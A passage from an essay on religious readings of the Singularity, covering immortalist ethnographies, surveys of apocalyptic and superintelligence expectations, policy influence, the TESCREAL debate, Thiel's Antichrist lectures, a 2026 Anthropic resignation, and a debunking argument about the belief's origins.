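Anthropologists who spend longer with smaller groups can learn things a questionnaire would miss. For *On Not Dying* (2020), Abou Farman did fieldwork among American immortalists, people who think technology can extend their own lives indefinitely. Some belong to cryonics organisations, which freeze people soon after legal death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Members act on this hope by signing contracts, often paying regular life insurance premiums to cover the cost, and wearing tags that list whom hospital staff should call.

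Geraci traces the hope of uploading to Jewish and Christian apocalypses, whereas Farman finds the source of immortalism in secular life itself. People who reject the soul and the afterlife still think that science and the universe will go on developing after they die, but that they will have no part in it. Secular people are also supposed to accept death, yet their doctors do all they can to postpone it. According to Farman, immortalists try to escape these tensions by imagining the self as information that could leave the body and take part in the future of the cosmos. His explanation is closer to Blumenberg's than to Löwith's, because people still ask a question to which they no longer have a religious answer.

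Fieldwork like Farman's is a good way to find out whether immortalists really talk and live like this. It can't establish whether they would have felt the same tensions in a country with no Christian past, or whether anyone will ever revive a frozen brain, since that depends on what freezing does to the tissue.

Anya Bernstein's *The Future of Immortality* (2019) is about similar people in Russia. She did her fieldwork among the owners of a small cryonics company, scientists who study ageing, amateur neurotechnologists and followers of Fedorov, the Moscow librarian. They disagreed about what a person is, and therefore about what has to survive: a body, a brain or only the information in it. Orthodox believers and secular transhumanists both claim Fedorov as a forerunner, although he wanted to resurrect everyone who had ever lived, while a cryonics company preserves only its customers. Their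 disputes over what he meant show that they have read him, so the ideas of some Russians have a direct religious source, which is hard to establish for Kurzweil's.

### Religion admitted and religion denied

Many transhumanists dislike the word "religious", but members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which started in Utah in 2006, are happy to use it. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki studied this group of mostly young Mormons and former Mormons for *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), following its meetings, writings and members' speculations about the future.

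Mormons believe that God has a body, that matter is eternal and that human beings can become gods, and they already perform baptisms on behalf of the dead. Members of the association draw on these teachings and expect technology to fulfil their promises. Some hope to bring back the dead through "quantum archaeology", in which a computer would reconstruct a particular person by working backwards from the traces the past has left.

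Bialecki's main finding is that explicit religion makes a difference to transhumanism. Mormon transhumanists add scripture, a God who has already advanced from human to divine, duties to their dead relatives, and a church that some have left and others are trying to stay in. They would have little to add if secular transhumanism were already a religion in all but name. Members also explain their theology to anyone who asks, so scholars don't have to uncover it.

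In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church in California for the worship of artificial intelligence. The church, called Way of the Future, had tax-exempt status, and Levandowski was its unpaid chief executive. Its stated mission was to develop and promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". It taught that people should welcome the Singularity as a step in evolution and that worship would help them live in harmony with the machines.

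Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to a civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, so the church had neither collected nor spent much. He reopened it in 2023 and said that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. That is his own count, and some commentators have wondered whether the church was a joke or a way to save tax. Way of the Future shows that someone can register the Singularity as a religion, but it is poor evidence that many people practise it.

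The larger transhumanist organisations call themselves philosophical or scientific. Geraci still counts them as religious because they give their members meaning, community and a hope of transcendence, though this depends on how one defines religion. The anthropologist Beth Singler explains their reluctance to call themselves religious in an interview with Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*. She says that people are comfortable discussing the big questions while ignoring religious answers, but uneasy about doing the "things" of religion, such as prayers and icons. By that standard, a cryonics member who wears a metal tag every day for the sake of a future life may be closer to religious practice than Levandowski's church was.

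### Blessings and chatbot gods

Singler has studied people outside such groups. Her curriculum vitae (Singler, 2026) lists ethnographic fieldwork among AI technologists and experts for a Cambridge project on human identity that ended in 2018, along with a survey of technological and pop-cultural sources on AI. In a 2020 article she collected tweets with the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". People used it, for instance, when a platform showed their work to a large audience or an app offered them good jobs. She reads the phrase as a sign that people think of AI in implicitly religious terms, and as evidence against the old idea that technology drives religion out.

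The tweets show that religious words come easily to people who depend on a system they can't see into, but how much the writers meant by them is less clear. A driver who gets three good fares in a row and writes that the algorithm has blessed her may be joking, much as an atheist can say "thank God". She also doesn't need to expect a Singularity, or even to have heard of one. Using AI within an established religion doesn't require a belief that history is about to end either. For example, a Swiss church offered visitors conversations with an AI Jesus in 2024, and a temple in Malaysia has an AI-powered statue of the sea goddess Mazu.

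Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made it easier to come across the full eschatology. For *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan held two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The first, of 49 turns and 43,000 words, was mostly about consciousness. The second, of 38 turns and 14,000 words, was about eschatology. In it, the model wrote a speech for Maitreya, the Buddha whom Buddhists expect in a future age, who announces "a new dispensation" and invites his listeners to create a paradise on Earth. In another passage, a new godlike intelligence lights up the cosmos, an image similar to one in *The Six Epochs*.

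Shanahan and Singler then traced this imagery to the scriptures of established religions, the writings of new religious movements, science fiction, the publications of small academic movements and the posts of little-known online communities. They suggest thinking of the model as playing a character who discusses such things, without deciding whether there is a mind behind the words.

Two conversations can't show how often ordinary users get replies like these, especially since Shanahan steered both towards spiritual themes. The study does show that a program trained on a vast amount of human writing can reassemble the expectation on request. Singler told Brickell that the result can look original to someone without a broad knowledge of religion and myth. She has found that the new AI gods people report fit existing types of theism, though these people believe they have discovered new information.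 An ordinary training corpus seems enough to explain these gods, although some see them as an expression of something like the collective unconscious.

### How many people expect the end of the world

A survey with a good sample and clear wording can show how common a belief is, which fieldwork with a few dozen or a few hundred people can't. The largest recent study of belief in the end of the world is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. Nearly one in three of these Americans thought the world would end in their lifetime.

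UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* calls the 1,409 respondents a national sample. But the researchers recruited them to compare Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, so the smaller groups are probably overrepresented. One in three is therefore a rough figure, though it is broadly similar to an earlier result from the Pew Research Center. Diamant's *In US, 39% of adults believe humanity is 'living in the end times'* (2022) puts the share who disagree at 58 per cent. The two surveys' questions differ slightly, since a Christian may think that the end times began long ago and will outlast her, while someone who expects a nuclear war may never use the phrase.

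Earlier studies mostly measured only whether people thought the end was near. Billet's questionnaire covers five things: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether a god will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Kurzweil would presumably answer that the great change is near, that humans will cause it without a god, and that it will be good.

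It seems unusual for a secular person to think the world will soon end happily. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief in divine causes and were also more inclined to see the end as a step towards something better. People with no religion scored very low on both and thought the end less near. These are group averages, so some individuals may well expect a good end without God.

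The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI). People who thought the end was near saw their assigned risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. People who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support them. Those who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk and yet supported extreme action more strongly, which puzzled the researchers. Perhaps some of them wanted to make sure the right ending came, but the study doesn't test this.

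Billet and colleagues found that conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking didn't explain these patterns. They can't show that the beliefs cause the reactions, because they assigned the risks at random but not the beliefs. They also didn't investigate which beliefs are true. Billet told UBC Psychology that apocalyptic stories have consequences "whether or not any particular apocalyptic narrative is accurate".

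### How many people expect superintelligence

Survey results about superintelligence vary widely with the wording of the question. The highest figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted that autumn. After reading short descriptions of the terms, 49 per cent expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute describes the first result as a majority, although it is just under half.

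*AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023 the median American adult already expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle a wide range of tasks) in two years and superintelligence in five. The first date has passed, and people will disagree about whether the prediction came true, depending on their definitions. Most respondents had no special knowledge of the subject, so the survey is a measure of public expectations and only weak evidence of how near superintelligence is.

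A Swedish study with a better sample got lower numbers. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents had to say whether or not AI will lead to each of several developments. In total, 33.9 per cent thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and only 28.4 per cent thought it would lead to computers and robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans.

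The wording of the questions may explain why more people expect superhuman machines than human-level ones. The second question covers every job, including plumbing and nursing, and people can easily imagine a machine that outwits governments but can't do those jobs. The first question also describes the machines as out of control, so a Swede who expected a friendly superintelligence, as Kurzweil does, had no suitable answer. Anyone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of losing control would presumably have answered that it won't happen, even though that is a frighteningly high chance.

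Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped their Swedish respondents by their pattern of answers. The largest group, with 47 per cent of respondents, was optimistic about medicine and living standards, and only about 11 per cent of its members expected uncontrollable superintelligence. About 65 per cent of the second group, which made up 42 per cent of respondents, expected it. The rest thought AI would do little good or harm.

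Expectations look still more modest when a panel is asked about the size of the change. In Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the public and specialists rated how much AI will have affected human society by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of human beings at 10. Kurzweil's Singularity would have to be a 10. In April and May 2026 the public's average was 7.25, barely up from 7.18 nine months earlier and lower than the experts' average.

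These results needn't contradict the American poll, since both the respondents and the questions were different. Someone can also expect superhuman AI within five years and still think life will go on much as before. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion implies that it wouldn't. Some respondents may have a reason to reject his argument, while others may never have thought about what would follow. We can't tell from the polls which is the case, so we can't conclude that half of Americans expect a radical break.

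### What people want from it

The American public is much less hopeful about AI than Singularity writers are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults, conducted in June and July 2026 using a panel recruited by probability sampling. Asked about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years, 18 per cent expected it to be positive, 39 per cent negative, and 35 per cent equally good and bad. Among heavy users of AI, 29 per cent expected a positive effect and 29 per cent a negative one. Among people who hadn't used it in the past month, 9 per cent were positive and 54 per cent negative.

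Medicine was the main exception. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 57 per cent expected AI to be good for medical research and 16 per cent expected it to be bad. In Sweden, 82.6 per cent expected major medical breakthroughs. So the public largely accepts Amodei's forecast about disease. It is much gloomier about work, and only 12 per cent of the Americans surveyed in the summer expected AI to have a positive effect there.

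The hope of a new body is even less popular. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* found that 59 per cent of Americans opposed uploading human minds to computers, and 71 per cent supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans. Many of these people agreed with Kurzweil that superintelligence was near, expecting it within a few years, but did not want most of what he hoped to get from it.

In September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents to a national poll were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These respondents don't necessarily expect extinction, since a person can rightly be concerned about a one per cent chance of it.

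### Whether religion predicts the expectation

The evidence mostly suggests that religious people are not drawn to the hope for the Singularity, though one might expect them to be if it is a form of religious hope. *God or the Machine* (2026) reports two surveys in which people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second measured how far 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat and examined possible reasons, including an aversion to "playing God" and the belief that God created people in his own image.

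Only one of the recent psychological studies included questions that named the Singularity. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, recruited 159 Americans through a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They defined the Singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving. Participants then rated statements such as "Technological singularity makes me feel good" and "Technological singularity would increase loneliness" from 1 to 5.

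More religious participants expected worse consequences from the Singularity, but the correlation was only 0.21, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Religiosity did not correlate significantly with fear of the Singularity or with general feelings about it. However, the correlation with fear was 0.15, just below the threshold of about 0.16 for significance in a sample of this size, so the survey doesn't establish that religious people expect bad consequences without fearing them. Nearly half of the participants also said they were not religious at all, which left few devout people to compare them with.

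Other studies have found that religion can make people more receptive to AI. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments by Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş. People prompted to think about God became more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations on films, financial products, dental treatment and romantic partners. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) found that religiosity may make people more likely to ask AI for moral advice, partly because they give it more authority as an adviser. People who dislike AI in general can still ask it for this kind of advice.

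Singler warns against asking which religion is most likely to accept or reject AI, because even the most hierarchical religions contain members who disagree. A single score for religiosity has a similar drawback. A Catholic who expects the world to last for ages and an evangelical who expects the Rapture next year can get the same score, although they disagree about whether a radical break is imminent.

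These studies also measured anxiety, perceived threats, consequences and the use of advice. None of these is the expectation itself, so the results don't show whether religious people think superintelligence is more likely or closer than other people do. Nor do they refute Geraci, since an atheist could have absorbed Western culture's apocalyptic ideas as thoroughly as a believer. Researchers could still test whether people who believe in a near, divinely caused end are more likely to expect superintelligence. They would only need to give the same people Billet's questionnaire and the Swedish questions, preferably with an extra question for those who think the machines will be friendly.

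## Cases of influence: funding, policy and conduct

People can say in a survey that they expect a radical break without changing how they live. To show that the expectation changed what someone did, we need evidence that they knew the idea, believed it, and would have acted differently without it. The last part is the hardest to establish. For example, a minister who quotes Kurzweil in a speech and then signs the budget her officials drafted a year earlier has spread the idea, but it has not affected how the government spends its money.

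### Washington and a university at NASA

Geraci takes four American cases from the 2000s as signs of real influence. In the first, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a 2001 conference on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and neuroscience. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, who edited the proceedings, wanted enhancing human performance to become a national priority at all levels of education. Both held senior posts at the foundation, which funds much American research. Bainbridge also helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make uploading possible.

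So at least one believer, Bainbridge, had a say in spending public money, which most such cases can't show. But Geraci doesn't identify a grant that went to a different project because of Bainbridge's beliefs, and the foundation would have funded nanotechnology and computing anyway. Comparing his grants with those of a colleague who didn't plan to be uploaded would give better evidence of influence than his memberships do.

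Kurzweil testified to Congress in April 2003 in support of a bill on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. He told members that "we're not staying with the limitations of biology". The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law that December. It lists enhanced human intelligence and artificial intelligence beyond human capacity among the concerns that the national programme must consider.

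That is documented influence of an idea on a law, though not necessarily Kurzweil's influence. The clause is cautionary, and Kurzweil was not the only person talking about such machines. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had urged scientists in a widely read 2000 *Wired* essay to give up research on technologies that could copy themselves. A legislator worried by Joy's essay might have wanted the same clause.

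Geraci also writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. The dates don't fit this claim very well. Federal spending rose from about $460 million in 2001 to about $860 million in 2003, and Congress had passed the 2003 budget before Kurzweil testified. The programme's other supporters gave more ordinary reasons, such as jobs and foreign competition.

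In 2007 the Joint Economic Committee of Congress published a report on nanotechnology that cites Kurzweil and discusses the Singularity. The report calls the technology's implications for society "difficult to overestimate" because a Singularity might happen. The committee can advise Congress but can't introduce legislation, and Geraci doesn't name a vote or a budget that changed because of the report. He also mentions a paper for a British government office that discusses intelligent machines seriously but describes them as unlikely. The only effect he reports from that paper is a public discussion held by some irritated scientists.

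Singularity University is a better case, because it would not have existed without the idea. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it at NASA's research park in California, with money from Google. It used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. It also ran ten-day courses for executives, which Diamandis said would give them a "forward looking radar" for the next five to ten years of their business.

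The founders clearly acted on their belief. Their students may not have shared it, since an executive can want to hear about robotics and meet investors without believing any prediction about 2045. Because the graduate programme was popular, someone could have run a decent test of its influence by comparing what the 40 people it admitted and the 40 who came closest to getting in did over the next ten years.

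### Waiting, rescuing and preventing

James Hughes, a sociologist who helped run the World Transhumanist Association, asked what conduct such expectations encourage. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), a blog post that puts his argument into Mormon terms, lists four risks. Utopian optimists overlook the dangers on the way to a better world, while apocalyptic pessimists expect only disaster. Fatalists wait because they think nobody can change what is coming. Under "exclusive messianism", everyone relies on a small group of rescuers. Hughes didn't want people to give up millennial hopes, because he thought the same energy could go into organised efforts to prevent catastrophes.

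In 2012 Hughes applied this to believers in the Singularity. Many of them thought that no war, ban or energy crisis could stop the trend, which would leave governments with little to do. He thought this partly explained why the belief appealed to libertarians. His example of messianism was Yudkowsky's institute, which aimed to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built a hostile one. Hughes preferred public research, safety regulation and fair access to new treatments.

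The four styles describe conduct better than they explain it. A libertarian may believe that technology is unstoppable because she already thinks governments are useless. Hughes was also a party to the quarrel. He was a leader of the left-wing transhumanists, and by his account the libertarians had pushed them off the association's board in 2009. People can also change style without changing their expectation, as Yudkowsky did when he turned from trying to build a superintelligence that would rescue humanity to campaigning against superintelligence.

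Hughes also warned in 2012 that violence was becoming more likely. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1996, and anarchists inspired by him had recently claimed attacks on nanotechnology laboratories and scientists. Hughes expected the next attackers to come from armed apocalyptic groups, especially Christian ones, that saw transhumanists as part of an evil plan. He thought believers in the Singularity were unlikely to attack anyone, because few had grown up with guns or lived near comrades they could plot with.

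Later events only partly match what Hughes feared. The Zizians were a small group that broke away from the rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning. They did live together and own guns, and the authorities have linked them to several killings since 2022. But the victims include a landlord, a married couple and a border guard, none of whom worked on AI, so beliefs about superintelligence are at most a distant cause. In November 2025 OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The alleged threat is closer to what Hughes feared, though it came from the fringe of a secular campaign, not from readers of biblical prophecy.

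### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who used to belong to one of the movements they criticise, make the much broader claim that a family of ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and Longtermism. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, and modern Cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer it. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

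The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Torres recalls that they kept having to list several movements after a single name. Bostrom was the most extreme case. He was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main organisation for effective altruism.

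Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres based their case on texts by leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that the TESCREAL movements have common roots in twentieth-century eugenics and share many members. They also found a shared eschatology, in which artificial general intelligence will bring either paradise or doom, and discriminatory attitudes, including an obsession with IQ. Billionaires such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz have together given the movements tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres say this funding has motivated much of the research on artificial general intelligence.

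That total is hard to interpret, because effective altruists also pay for malaria nets. Statements by the founders of AI companies are better evidence. In February 2023 Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI and had helped DeepMind find funding when few investors would consider it. He added that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, thus apparently helped two of the leading AI companies get started. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but the claim has no obvious benefit for OpenAI.

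In the best-known reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find surprising, for example that the future will soon become very strange. But sharing assumptions isn't the same as sharing an ideology. Republicans and Democrats both think citizens should elect their leaders, so a medieval peasant might struggle to tell the parties apart. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to the deaths of sick people whom AI could have saved. If the same assumptions lead to both conclusions, they can't by themselves explain why companies are racing to build AI.

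In the Truthdig conversation, Torres answers that the two camps imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly on how likely AI is to kill everyone first. That seems right about the utopia, but anyone who wants to predict what Yudkowsky or Andreessen will do next needs to know how likely each of them thinks that outcome is.

Torres also accuses these movements of dangerous conduct. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* charges that some members have flirted with the idea of assassinating AI researchers, and that others have called for policies that could raise the risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that no thinker in these movements, major or minor, supports harassment. Yudkowsky did defend a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries building forbidden AI, but Brennan points out that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Much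 of the other conduct on Torres's list is ordinary, such as raising funds and advising people on talking to journalists.

Hughes had himself criticised some of the people the TESCREAL thesis targets, but he thought the thesis worked like a conspiracy theory. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) features Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who wrote an essay together against the thesis. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their talk of millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. The reply is neat, but it has the same weakness as the critics' link between TESCREAL and eugenics, since neither ancestry shows why anyone is building or opposing AI today.

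Gebru and Torres answer one objection by saying that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many of the people in it don't hold them. That could be true, since a few founders can start something that thousands of others join for a salary. But it also makes the thesis harder to test, because an engineer who has never heard of Cosmism doesn't count against it. Gebru and Torres therefore need to say what evidence would count against their thesis.

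### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was once the main funder of Yudkowsky's institute. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before Christ returns. The lectures were off the record, but *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* obtained recordings.

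Thiel argued that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about the end of the world. People frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government that promised peace and safety and put a stop to science. His examples of the type were Yudkowsky, whose work he had once funded, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. On this view, a treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe looks like a step towards such a government, which would be a worse catastrophe.

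In his lectures, Thiel uses the end of the world as a reason to do less, whereas critics of apocalyptic belief generally fear that people who expect the end will support extreme measures to prevent it. Billet's survey found a similar reluctance to act among people who expected God to bring about the end.

The theology probably didn't change Thiel's own conduct. By 2012 he was already funding both a project to build floating cities beyond the reach of any government and a political committee that backed the libertarian Ron Paul. He also invests in AI companies, which stand to gain from light regulation. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that an Antichrist might well use the surveillance tools that Thiel's companies were building. Thiel didn't think he was doing the Antichrist's work. The lectures could still matter if they give religious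 voters a new reason to oppose AI safety laws, but we would need to find voters or politicians who changed their minds after hearing the argument to establish that.

### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher, added that more senior employees tend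 to be more worried.

Critics answered that such warnings are advertising. A company that says its product could end the world is also calling it extremely powerful, and strict regulation might keep smaller competitors out. Coxon anticipated this, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." His account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives some support to that claim, since he said he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at the lab at three years, but he had spent most of those years at OpenAI.

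Coxon resigned over his fear of extinction, and his giving up shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he still owns some in OpenAI. It doesn't show that he is right about extinction or establish the motives of those who stayed, including Hubinger and Marks, who apparently shared his fear.

The usual reason for staying is that someone worse would build the technology first. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Marks described the situation as a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals but feared it would have to. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" in the company about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify going ahead.

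Gilman also explains the affair in religious terms, as a new case of what Voegelin called immanentizing the eschaton, in which a small circle of initiates believe they are about to deliver the last judgment. He casts Altman and Amodei as its prophets. This captures the grandeur of the language rather well, but the security dilemma, which Gilman describes in the same essay, already explains why people go on building what they fear. The comparison with Voegelin's initiates is also imperfect, since they were supposed to be certain and Hubinger gave a probability.

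The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, Gilman's podcast guest that week, called it "kind of silly" to think that AI must either make us immortal or kill us all. Kelly has been enthusiastic about technology for decades, and he expects it to keep making life slightly better and creating new problems, without ever reaching a final state. His example shows that people can be keen to build AI without expecting history to end.

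Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. A July 2026 appeal by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, who asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, also drew less attention. Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. The other is that the public was already angry about data centres. In one recent poll, 77 per cent of respondents were worried about rising electricity prices.

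Politicians also responded quickly. Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The expectation itself may not have been what moved them, since a politician whose voters are complaining about electricity bills has a good reason to restrict AI companies even if she thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense.

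### Belief or competition

Profit, competition and technical success could explain much of the conduct in these cases without any eschatology. Language models worked, customers paid for them, and no company wanted to fall behind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists profit and national security among the causes of the race, along with motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits us. The belief can therefore result from the conduct, when people who earn a great deal by building AI come to think that it will save the world, or at least that nobody could have stopped it.

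Some of what company leaders write fits this account. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by Altman and Amodei and finds that both make general AI look like the natural end point of human progress. Altman, for instance, wrote that deep learning (the method behind today's AI) worked, but not that people had bet enormous sums on it. This makes the outcome look as if nobody chose it, which is convenient for the people who did. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* speculates that Altman sincerely feared AI in 2015 and dropped the fear once it became inconvenient. But convenience doesn't explain everything he has said since, because he was warning about AI again in the days before Coxon resigned.

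Profit also can't explain how the belief began. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that researchers were working on the danger years before these companies existed. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In an email to Musk that year, which became public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email already shows competition, but it was over a machine that nobody knew how to build or sell, and only people who took the expectation seriously would have entered that race.

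The expectation of a Singularity seems likely to have done more to start the AI race than to keep it going. Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017, yet his company, Meta, went on to spend as heavily on AI as almost anyone. He began promising superintelligence only in 2025, after that spending had begun and years after his rivals had made the same promise. Still, a belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage must make winning seem more important.

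Better evidence would come from cases where belief and financial interest favor different choices. If investors lost interest in AI, people in it for the profit would leave, while believers would carry on with less money, as they did in the 2000s. Board minutes and internal messages would also help, since they record what people said when they weren't trying to impress customers or regulators. Researchers could also compare companies that face similar competition but have leaders with different expectations, to see whether the believers spend more on safety or hold back products that would have sold. Coxon's decision to give up his shares is evidence of this kind about one employee, but a company that gave up a year's lead because of its own warnings would be much stronger evidence.

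## Does a religious form count against the prediction?

Critics who say the Singularity resembles religious hopes often mean this as a reason not to expect it. The crudest form of this argument is the genetic fallacy, which is calling a belief false because of where it came from. Johannes Kepler placed the sun at the centre of the planets partly because he thought it a fitting image of God the Father, but the planets do orbit the sun. When the novelist Charlie Stross linked the Singularity to Fedorov's hope of raising the dead, a reader in a LessWrong discussion of Stross called the argument "guilt-by-association with some interesting historical tidbits thrown in".

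A debunking argument has a more limited conclusion, which is that people have no good reason for a belief because what caused them to hold it has no connection with whether it is true. A gambler who feels sure her horse will win because she needs the money for rent may be right. But her need doesn't affect how fast the horse runs, so her confidence shouldn't influence anyone else's bet.

### The argument in five steps

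At its strongest, the debunking argument against the Singularity goes like this:

1. People expect the Singularity because it answers old wishes, above all the wish to escape death.
2. Those wishes would have led people to expect it whether or not it was coming.
3. So the fact that people expect it is no evidence that it will happen.
4. There is no other good evidence that it will happen.
5. So nobody is justified in expecting it.

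The first claim has a cultural version and a psychological one. Geraci attributes the belief to apocalyptic ideas in Western culture. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, uses terror management theory in *Software Immortals* (2012). According to this theory, people know they will die, find this terrifying, and calm themselves by believing in some kind of immortality. Proudfoot calls the Singularity a "new-and-improved therapy for death anxiety". She adds in a footnote that this explanation doesn't falsify the prediction, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion.

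Fear of death is a plausible reason to believe in uploading, but a much less plausible reason to believe in an intelligence explosion, which offers a frightened person no obvious comfort. Hubinger, for example, fears that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. The mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, in which minds design better minds, is also mostly missing from the older literature. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that very few of the forerunners his commentators found in theology and science fiction centre on it.

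The second claim, that wishes would have produced the expectation in any case, doesn't easily explain the timing. People have wanted to escape death for as long as there are records, but hardly anyone expected superintelligent machines until there were computers. A constant wish can't by itself explain a new expectation, so the expectation must have been partly a response to computers. It could still be wrong, since early computers might have impressed people just as much if superintelligence were impossible.

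Wishing for a technology, unlike wishing for rain, can also help make the belief that it will come true. People who want a vaccine build laboratories to develop one, and some of the people who expected superintelligence later founded companies to build it. For both reasons, the belief is probably a little more likely to spread if the Singularity is coming than if it isn't.

### An illustration with invented numbers

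Bayes's theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and believers in the Singularity can hardly object to it. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky called it "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition".

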